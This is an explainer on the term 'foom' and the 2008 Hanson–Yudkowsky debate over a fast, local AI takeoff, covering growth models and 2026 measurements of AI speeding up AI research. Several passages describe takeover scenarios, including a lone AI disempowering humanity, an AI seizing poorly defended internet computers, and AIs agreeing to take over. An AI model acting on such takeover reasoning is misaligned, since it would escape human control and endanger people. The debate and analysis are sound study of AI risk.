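# The word "foom" and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff

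## What does "foom" mean, and how did the debate come about?

"Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway rise in the abilities of one artificial intelligence (AI) that takes it far beyond everything else in the world within weeks or hours. The word became a term of art in late 2008, when Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog called Overcoming Bias, spent about five weeks arguing over whether such a rise was likely. Yudkowsky thought it was a serious possibility, while Hanson thought it was very unlikely.

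Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who draws on the study of economic growth. Before turning to economics, he did AI research from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason magazine. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, had written about self-improving machines since his teens. He worked at a small nonprofit, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on how to build a powerful AI whose aims would be safe for people. The two had moved in the same circles for years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* includes both among the notable members of that list, a 1990s forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Overcoming Bias was about systematic errors in human thinking. The Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page describes it as a group blog in the years before LessWrong, which now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, started in 2009.

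Hanson and Yudkowsky differed over how to reason about the problem before the debate proper began. At a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested that they describe it with production functions, the formulas economists use to relate inputs to outputs, and then check whether Yudkowsky's theory fit recorded growth curves. In a post included in the ebook of their exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers.

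### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about is much older than the word "foom." In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, asked what would follow if someone built a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, the machine could design a better machine than humans could, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion." His argument rests on a feedback loop in which each machine designs the next. It leaves open how long each round would take, whether the loop would run inside one machine or across a whole industry, and whether each round would be as easy as the last. If every improvement is much harder to find than the one before, the loop could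 run forever without causing an explosion.

When Hanson seemed to treat the idea as Yudkowsky's own, Yudkowsky answered that this gave him too much credit. He said that the idea was Good's and that plenty of other AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson replied that he knew the idea was not new, but he found the existing accounts vague compared with economists' arguments about growth. He wanted to be pointed to the best one so that he could criticize it.

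### Where the word came from

No such account appeared, so Hanson wrote one himself in a post called "AI Go Foom," published on 19 November 2008. The ebook dates it to 10 November, but that must be a mistake, because the post opens by quoting another that Hanson published on 18 November. In it he tried to state Yudkowsky's case in three steps. First, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a human brain cannot do. Second, a mind that works on improving itself grows faster as it gets smarter. Third, a system with a faster growth rate eventually overtakes the others, however far behind it starts. A single computer might therefore go, within a few days, from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Hanson asked whether this summary was close enough to Yudkowsky's view to be worth a response.

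Yudkowsky, who said he was in a hurry, replied in the comments with a different formulation. He proposed taking any reasonable curve that fits the history of evolution and human invention, and applying it to an AI that puts much of its output back into improving its own efficiency. He said the result would be flat if the AI is below a certain threshold of ability, and "FOOM" if it is above.

"Foom" is a sound effect, like one a comic book might print over a burst of flame or a muffled explosion. It is not an acronym, although the capital letters have led more than one newcomer to ask what it stands for. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, tentatively suggests that it may imitate the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume.

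No known record shows who first applied "foom" to AI. Hanson's title is the earliest use in this sense that readers who searched have reported, but he may not have coined it. The word appears only in the title of his post, in mock-primitive grammar and without explanation, which suggests he expected readers to get the joke. The phrase may well have already been circulating in conversation or comment threads. The idea behind "flat or FOOM" is older. A 1998 message to the Extropians list, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, predicts that a self-enhancing AI would advance in sharp snaps separated by bottlenecks, because "either the going is easy or the going is very hard." Each gain in intelligence would either bring enough extra efficiency to keep the reaction going or fail to do so.

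Yudkowsky defined the term on 1 December 2008 in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement," his name for an AI improving the abilities it uses to make further improvements. He was defending the claim that some AI's capability would increase fast and locally. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant that the AI would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around," able to produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules.

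Read strictly, this makes "foom" the name of a destination, though the word sounds like an event, and nobody kept to that meaning. According to a wiki summary quoted in the LessWrong rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the post concludes with a prediction that a process turned on itself will either "flatline, or FOOM," where the word clearly means an event. Hanson had already used it as a verb in *Stuck In Throat* (2008), another attempt to restate his opponent's view, in which the AI starts out slow and quiet and then "fooms," going from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week.

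### How the meaning drifted

Later writers have kept different parts of the 2008 idea. Some reserve "foom" for a takeoff that an AI brings about by improving itself. By this definition, a very fast takeoff would not be a foom if it happened because a laboratory found a cache of alien technology and leapt ahead overnight. AISafety.info uses the word more loosely, roughly as a synonym for "hard takeoff," which it defines as a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, whatever the cause.

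*The Curve of Capability*, a skeptical essay on LessWrong, argues that the essential feature of foom, and the reason people find it both frightening and attractive, is that a small group gains power and pulls away from the rest of the world. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, also by a critic, includes the outcome for humanity in its definition, so that foom means an AI becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent in days or hours and then disempowers or kills humanity. Yudkowsky's definition had left out what the AI would do with its position. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025, Byrnes again separated foom from "doom", which he covered in another post. He defines foom as the scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.

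The word has since reached the general press. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for the German news magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) uses it for software that optimizes itself and might overtake humans intellectually within a short time. This usage keeps the ideas of self-improvement and speed, but the article's headline and opening summary do not mention a single system that leaves everyone else behind.

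These differences determine whether two people who use the word actually disagree. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a mechanism, Good's loop, while "hard takeoff" refers to a speed. Foom in Yudkowsky's sense of December 2008 requires that speed and also requires one AI to end up far ahead of the rest, which he expected to happen through the loop. According to AISafety.info, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff, in which growth eventually becomes very fast but stays continuous. The same site says Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by human engineers may produce leaps big enough to matter before any AI starts improving itself, which would be a hard takeoff without much of a loop. So evidence that AI systems help to build their successors bears directly on the intelligence explosion, but it bears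 on foom only if the process is also very fast and concentrated in one AI.

### The exchange and the ebook

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about this in June 2008. In a post of 20 June, "Outside View of the Singularity," Hanson argued that growth has suddenly sped up a handful of times in history, and that machine intelligence might well cause the next jump. "Singularity" was then the popular word for a future time when technological progress becomes extremely fast, but writers used it so inconsistently that many in the field have since stopped using it. Three days later Yudkowsky posted what he called "a down payment" on his own views, saying that an AI able to redesign itself would break with everything since the first living thing.

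Hanson reopened the matter on 12 November with a post called "Fund UberTool?", which asks readers to imagine they are venture capitalists. A company has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, keep using better tools to make even better ones, and come out only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The post does not mention AI. He waited until the third post, on 15 November, to ask why anyone who laughed at UberTool should worry about a small team of AI minds, or a single one, doing the same thing.

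Both men posted from the 18th until the middle of December, sometimes more than once a day. The ebook's table of contents lists 27 posts by Hanson in the debate proper, 25 by Yudkowsky, and three by guests, of which Carl Shulman wrote two and the economist James Miller one. The guests wrote about brain emulation, the route to machine intelligence that Hanson favored, in which engineers copy a particular person's brain into software in enough detail that the copy thinks and works as that person would. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, and they debated again, live, in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

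MIRI published the ebook in 2013. It is 730 pages long, according to *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (Häggström, 2013), a review by a Swedish statistician whose views were somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's. After the 2008 posts, it contains two posts on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, on which the two men agreed), a transcript of the live debate, two later posts by Hanson, and a summary of the whole dispute that MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala to write in 2012. Häggström judged the summary fair and competent but could not see why anyone who had read the debate would need it. He thought much better of the last item, Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics," which is about 150 pages long and makes the old arguments more rigorously.

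The ebook is an imperfect record of the 2008 debate. It prints only some of the comments under each post. The posts are mostly in chronological order, but the editor moved some to suit the argument. Yudkowsky's piece of 23 June, for example, comes right after "AI Go Foom," so it reads like a reply to a post that Hanson wrote five months later. The foreword also mentions minor updates and corrections, including to the debate's vocabulary. In the ebook, the June piece is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion," while LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists it under its original title, "Optimization and the Singularity." The change may have been made because the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name the year the book came out. The blog is the better source for which terms each author used in 2008.

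### Common ground

On 18 November, the day before "AI Go Foom," Hanson posted "Setting the Stage," which listed what he believed he and Yudkowsky already agreed on. By his account, both thought machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it deserved attention now. They thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 gave no strong reason to expect it in the next few decades. People might get there by emulating brains, or by writing the program directly with the help of a few big insights and many small ones. Somebody should be working on how to make such machines "friendly." The two were also close on method, at least on paper, agreeing that deep theory can beat crude trend-fitting and that long-run trends suggest something about the future without settling it. Yudkowsky objected to none of these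 points in the reply that the ebook reprints.

They differed a little over which route would get there first. Hanson expected it to be emulation, and Yudkowsky expected direct programming. Hanson thought their main disagreement was over the chance that one hand-built AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

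Over the following weeks, the disagreement split into three. The first was about speed. Hanson thought the next jump in growth might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, but he did not believe an AI could double its abilities in an hour. The second was about whether the gains from self-improvement would stay within one project or spread to competitors, suppliers and customers, as the gains from farming and industry largely had. The third was about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons, where one deep insight might change everything at once. Hanson thought most of what makes a mind capable is content, a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills that somebody has to accumulate piece by piece.

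## Why would self-improvement be explosive, and can history tell us?

Yudkowsky's case for a very fast takeoff rests on what he called an optimization process, meaning anything that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car would almost never produce a working vehicle, but human engineers design them routinely. Natural selection, which has no mind, produces things as improbable as a cat. Yudkowsky wanted to know what determines how fast such processes work.

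In one post in his ebook with Hanson, Yudkowsky traced the speed of improvement to the opportunities nearby, the resources for searching and the efficiency of the search. Opportunities are good when many better designs are only a small change away from the current one. Resources might be the number of animals in a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much useful searching the process gets out of those resources, which depends on how the process works.

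Yudkowsky thought that efficiency had hardly ever changed. Natural selection copies organisms with small errors and keeps the copies that reproduce best. This has produced an enormous variety of creatures, but they almost never changed the process itself. Sex was a rare exception, because it let natural selection combine genes from two parents. Human invention follows a similar pattern. Writing and science help people think, but people still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. Yudkowsky compared this pattern to a search that leaps from island to island, finding better ones, though "the jumper doesn't change its legs." In his terms, the object level (the things being improved) changed constantly while the meta level (whatever does the improving) stayed "protected."

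Progress can still speed up, because one invention makes others possible. Yudkowsky accepted that this alone could produce exponential growth, but he pointed out that nearly all recorded acceleration had happened while the minds doing the improving stayed the same. An AI that understood its own program well enough to rewrite it would remove that limit, since each gain in ability would help it find the next.

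### The wheelbarrow and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, that distance grows exponentially. Suppose two wheelbarrows start at the one-meter mark, moving at ten centimeters a minute. After two hours, the one at constant speed has reached the 13-meter mark, and the other, if nothing slows it, is more than 160 kilometers away.

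The picture shows why feedback makes growth accelerate, but not how fast a real AI would improve. Speed could rise by a tenth of the distance every minute or every century. Yudkowsky had been making a stronger version of the argument since his teens. In his version, engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling would take two years, but the engineers would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings would add up to four years.

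Yudkowsky expected "flat or FOOM," with little in between, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942, each round of splitting atoms set off another about 1.0006 times as large. Over 10,000 rounds, that factor makes the reaction about 400 times as large, while a factor of 0.9994 would shrink it to about 0.25% of its starting size. If improvements to an AI trigger further improvements in the same way, a barely noticeable gain in its programming ability could carry it over the threshold at which improvements compound instead of dying out. He therefore thought a smooth, gentle takeoff would require the returns on each improvement to fall within a narrow range.

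The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the factor stays constant. Each fission in a reactor is much like the last, whereas someone improving a program will probably make the easy improvements first. If a factor of 1.0006 fell by a millionth each round, it would drop below 1 after about 600 rounds, and the quantity would peak only 20% above where it started. So the AI has to stay above the threshold while the remaining problems get harder.

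Yudkowsky had considered the objection that each equal step in ability might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answered that natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, had turned apes into humans without needing exponentially more time for each step. That is some evidence that better minds don't become hopelessly hard to find between ape and human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond human intelligence.

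### Shulman's equation

Carl Shulman put the loop into an equation in his guest post on brain emulation. He imagined a project that has just learned to run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer costs. From then on, the supply of computers limits its research more than the supply of experts does. Shulman wrote *s* for the researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* for the project's hardware, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore adds research at the rate *h* × *e*. But *e* depends on *s*, because the researchers are working on making emulations cheaper to run:

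ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman gave no numbers, but invented ones show how much depends on the returns to research. Let *s* start at 1 and keep the hardware fixed. If *h* × *e* equals 0.1*s* per year, *s* doubles every 6.9 years, indefinitely. If it equals 0.1√*s*, each doubling takes longer than the last (about 8 years, then 12, then 17). If it equals 0.1*s*^1.5, *s* becomes infinite after 20 years. The model must fail before then, since no real quantity becomes infinite, but it could stay accurate while *s* grows enormously.

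Shulman emphasized hardware. A government could give the project a large share of a country's computers, replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of emulated ones. He thought that ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would set off an immediate explosion. In these examples, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner. The doubling time under steady growth falls from 6.9 years to 0.69, and the growth that reached infinity in 20 years gets there in two. That could leave people much less time to react, but hardware alone doesn't turn slowing growth into runaway growth.

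Yudkowsky's 2013 report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics," centers on how much extra thinking a mind gets back when it invests thinking in improving how it thinks, and what happens when it reinvests the gain. He drew on the evolution of the human brain, among other cases, to argue that the returns on such investment had not been falling steeply, though he treated the matter as an open research problem. In effect, he had accepted Hanson's earlier demand for curves that someone could compare with evidence.

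### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson expected great speed too, but he got there by looking at how growth had changed in the past. He divided history into growth modes, long periods of fairly steady growth that each ended in a jump to a much faster rate. His figures were roughly these:

| Growth mode | Began about | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size of the largest) | 550 million years ago | 30-odd million years |
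| Humans living by hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 200 to 300 years ago | 15 years |

Each jump made growth between 65 and 250 times faster. Another jump of that size would cut the present doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself estimated a slightly shorter doubling time, between a week and a month. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

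Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as it had after earlier jumps. In his emulation scenario, engineers quickly find ways to run emulated brains hundreds or thousands of times more cheaply, and then such savings become hard to find. A richer society can afford to attack the harder problems, and after a few years it might reach an even faster growth mode. Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and said that most fooms might well be slow, so somebody needed to show why a particular one would be fast.

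### Trends or causes?

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was "drawing the wrong graph" by plotting results against time instead of comparing the effort put into the search with its results. He asked readers to imagine that the next big innovation was a series of drugs, each raising IQ by five points. He could believe that the economy would then double every seven years. He thought a self-improving AI would be completely different, yet Hanson's trend gave the same forecast for both. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the candidates for the next innovation and did not assume that each would have the same effect. He added that he was using well-tested ideas from social science, while Yudkowsky was using a new, untested theory.

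Hanson tried to test this idea. He reasoned that if changes to the improver matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come when a new kind of improver appeared, first natural selection and then brains with a shared culture. The next largest jumps should have come from cells, sex, writing and science, which improved an existing process. Everything else should have mattered much less.

The historical record didn't fit the theory very well. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them improved the process of evolution, and none introduced a new process. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had changed growth rates by similar amounts, but the theory seemed to require the first change to be much larger. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as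 farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson thought farming began once people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many societies without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a large, dense economy to support them.

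Yudkowsky objected at once, in June 2008, that Hanson had read too much into his remarks, and he replied at length in November. He argued that changes to the meta level are rare, so most of history consists of one ordinary invention leading to another, and some of those are huge. He also thought Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, a fixed supply of rabbits may support fewer of the new wolves than of the old ones. To find out whether sex sped up evolution, Yudkowsky would have looked at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which population counts don't show. He also thought farming did affect the search, because it fed far more people and freed some of them to specialize.

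Hanson had already asked in June, in a comment under the post that set out his test, why anyone should expect a change to the meta level to cause a future speedup if such changes had no clear connection with past ones. He raised the point again after the longer reply in November, saying he couldn't imagine how Yudkowsky could be very confident in abstractions that he couldn't connect to the historical record or other data. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to draw easy conclusions from his theory, and that these needed less support than a forecast of an exact doubling time. A biologist, for example, can be sure of finding no rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period without being able to predict how fast rabbits evolve.

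I. J. Good's loop is hard to test against history because no past machine could redesign itself. Hanson was still right that Yudkowsky's theory had so many adjustable parts that almost any history would fit it, which should have limited Yudkowsky's confidence about timescales. But Hanson's alternative rested on four growth modes, measured in brain sizes, populations and economic output, with no agreed cause for the jumps between them. Such a series can suggest that another jump is possible, but it can't show that a machine rewriting itself would affect growth the way farming did. By the end of this exchange, Hanson had accepted that changes to the meta level may well be bigger than the average innovation, and Yudkowsky had denied that they must always be bigger.

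Economists and AI researchers have since combined the two approaches, using growth theory to model the cause that interested Yudkowsky. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reviews these models. Several start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory, in which researchers produce ideas but sometimes duplicate one another's work and find that new ideas get harder to come by. If AI systems do the research, making them more efficient amounts to hiring more researchers. With computing power held constant, efficiency *A* then improves at a rate proportional to *A*^r, where

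r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much additional researchers contribute after accounting for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and the model reaches infinity in finite time, like the *s*^1.5 case of Shulman's equation. If β is larger, growth stays slower than exponential.

Ord shows that the choice between those outcomes is partly an artifact of the formula. If *A* improves at the rate *A* log *A*, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This would still feel explosive to anyone living through it, because an *A* that starts at 2 passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three.

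Ord also discusses the "generation time", which is how long it takes to get from one AI to its successor. If the generation time is fixed, the curve cannot reach infinity by any particular date, however large the gain in each round. The story of the engineers who live inside their own computers works only if every new chip arrives in half the time of the last, but at some point they would have to wait for a factory. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when the generation time can't shrink any further. This makes a literal singularity less likely, but there could still be a very large jump before the limit.

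### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Some of these questions can now be measured, because AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. The increase in code also doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, because coding is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's day and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would get only twice as much done.

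The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

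The estimate is rough. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule that out. He also notes that the result surprised many people, including METR's own team.

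For overall progress to double, the researchers themselves must speed up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, doubling research output with the same computers takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of perhaps ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

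Her figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. If she is right, the calculation gives some support to each side of the debate. The feedback loop exists and is already strong enough to change the pace of research, but ten times the labor yields only twice the progress. An explosion depends on whether the next generation of models adds enough research labor to overcome that loss again. One doubling can't show whether progress is settling at a new steady rate, as Hanson's growth modes would suggest, or is on the early part of a much steeper curve. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

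A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. It also thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

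## Would one project pull ahead, or would the gains spread?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence could bring extremely fast growth, but they disagreed about who would benefit. In a local takeoff, one AI or project outgrows the rest of the world combined, while in a global takeoff the whole economy speeds up and many competitors share the gains. Hanson expected a global takeoff. When he began to wrap up the debate on 7 December 2008, he wrote that locality seemed to be "the real sticking point."

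In a global takeoff, AIs and their owners would still need suppliers and customers, so they would have reasons to respect property and keep the peace. A single AI that had outgrown everyone wouldn't need anyone else, and humanity's fate would depend on its goals. Hanson put the chance of such an AI suddenly arising at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. He still approved of somebody working on the problem, but worried that people who overestimated the danger would neglect more likely futures.

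### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to improve its tools in secret until it could dominate most industries. Tools often do help people make other tools, which then help them improve the first ones. But Hanson thought such loops usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's investors would need a reason to think it had found another and could keep the gains to itself.

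Hanson thought the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computers. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had foreseen the important tools long before most people, and he had a skilled team that used its own inventions. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having taken over anything. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

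Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. Most of the work of writing, for example, happens in parts of the brain that a word processor doesn't improve. If Engelbart expected to make writers 20% more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Yudkowsky would have worried more about a tool that raised its user's IQ with each use. Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from outside. A group that produces 1% of the progress it uses would speed up its overall progress by only 0.5% if it became 50% more productive.

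Hanson asked if Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only gains that people could reinvest in making still better tools. This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also means a local takeoff would be hard to achieve, because an AI project would have to do most of the work that drives its progress, including work that it now leaves to chip makers and other laboratories.

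### Can rivals copy the leader?

Hanson listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors buy from one another, follow the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but gave most weight to a factor he added, how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He also pointed out that many people can use the same design, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs off them.

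Hanson put the most weight on how easily innovations leak to rivals. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes couldn't cross between the species, so improvements spread only as humans multiplied. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbors could watch and copy them. Hanson asked what would stop rivals from copying an AI's discoveries in the same way.

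Yudkowsky had approached the chimpanzee comparison from the other side, in a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence before. The skeptic can't see why early humans should pull ahead alone when chimpanzees share 95% of their genes. He expects the two species at least to trade, since in economic theory both sides can gain even if one is worse at everything. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth.

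Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would have a similar problem sharing what they learned. Two programs could both learn to recognize an apple but store that knowledge in incompatible forms. An AI would therefore find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to an AI with a different design. He noted that AI developers in 2008 hardly ever bought ready-made knowledge for their programs, preferring to start from raw examples.

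Hanson replied that new technologies usually come in many incompatible versions before people settle on a few standards. Some early cars, for instance, ran on steam. He said academics had little reason to make their programs compatible because they mainly wanted to write papers, but companies with customers would try harder.

Hanson was largely right about this. Some developers now publish open-weight models, releasing the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can run such a model or train it further, which is much like buying the ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky couldn't find in 2008. Moving a single skill from one model to another with a different design is still hard, but developers can often get around this by training one model on the other's answers.

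The chimpanzee comparison therefore does little to show that one AI would leave all other AIs behind, though it better supports the idea that AIs could leave humans behind. Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs traded improvements freely, people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains, and the AIs might agree to take over without caring what happened to us. That would be a disaster for humanity even if no single AI pulled ahead.

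Others have since questioned whether the comparison shows that AI progress will be sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an objection from Paul Christiano, who expects a slower takeoff. He argues that chimpanzees weren't selected for skill with technology, so a few simple changes could produce large gains. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer easy gains to find. Yudkowsky granted that the curve for AI should look at least somewhat different, but he didn't accept that it would be smooth.

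### Trade and self-sufficiency

Hanson thought local takeoff was one of many "dreams of autarky," or self-sufficiency. In a 1999 essay, he had complained that futurists kept imagining space colonies, factories and AIs that made nearly everything they needed, much as a small tribe does. Isolated groups are becoming more capable, he wrote, but groups that trade with the rest of the world are still far ahead.

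Bryan Caplan, another economist, sided with Hanson in a 2013 post for Econlib, saying that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all. He doubted that it would arrive, because even very clever people who study intelligence don't seem to make themselves smarter, and because self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. But people can't edit their own brains as a program might edit its code. Such a process can also level off far above human ability, and one project might still reach that level first.

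Yudkowsky used molecular nanotechnology to explain when self-sufficiency might become realistic. A factory that could build copies of itself and make its own solar cells wouldn't have to wait for suppliers, so each improvement could lead to the next much sooner. Even then, he thought a gradual race was possible, in which one country's machines could make 90% of their own parts, another's could make 50%, and both countries still had nuclear missiles.

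He thought the race would become much less stable if the researchers were emulations. If they ran at 10,000 times human speed, a country that got a new idea fifty minutes before its rivals would have almost a year of research time to build on it, and its researchers might spend that year making themselves even faster. A laboratory result that would be ordinary technology news today could then cause a military crisis.

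Hanson answered that automation doesn't have to make production local. Different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to one another, as they do now. This is a good reason to doubt that high automation alone would make a project self-sufficient. But if a project did become self-sufficient, how much its lead mattered would depend on how fast it was growing. A one-day lead would put it ahead by about 2% if its abilities doubled every month, and by a factor of about 17 million if they doubled every hour. Hanson recognized this connection, and he found Yudkowsky's timescale so hard to believe partly because it was much shorter than the usual gap between competing teams.

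### The race to emulate a brain

The participants worked out their disagreement in most detail for brain emulation, which Hanson thought would probably come first. He didn't think anyone could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1% chance of success, but if it cost under a billion, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid. Once one group had a working emulation, investors would pour money into the race. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways of emulating a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

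The leader would then try to make its emulations cheaper. Once they cost much less than human workers, it would start selling their services despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be too tempting. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them. The winning company could make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson didn't think that either would take over the world.

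In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky included in their ebook, Carl Shulman argued that copying would change this. A company could scan a few experts who shared its aims and copy them millions of times. The copies would form a cartel with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale." A government could choose people for their loyalty, test their copies exhaustively and keep restoring them from saved versions so that their values didn't drift. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

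Hanson thought a company would choose people to emulate for their sanity and earning power, and that their copies wouldn't necessarily stay united, since even twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman saw a problem in Hanson's own scenario, in which owners would train an emulation, make many copies and delete them when their skills became obsolete. Suppose Google is running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice when a new programming language makes them unprofitable. The owners may lose their property if the Alices can resist. But if the owners can make them submit, a government could use the same methods to control a much more ambitious project.

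Hanson replied that people in many poor societies had accepted early death without totalitarian rule, and that owners could replace copies gradually or promise them retirement on cheap, slow computers. This answers the claim that his economy would need fanatically obedient workers, but a government could still want such workers and select them. Shulman showed how a leader might turn a technical advantage into political power, though he had to assume that the advantage would last long enough.

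Hanson also thought Shulman was making a basic economic mistake, since getting rich from emulations doesn't necessarily make a company better at improving them. Yudkowsky objected that the leader could use its own cheap emulations as researchers. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which here means what the leader gives up by not renting its emulations to others. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and could be rented out for $100. If the leader uses the engineer for its own research, it gives up that $100, so its research labor is no cheaper than anyone else's. James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

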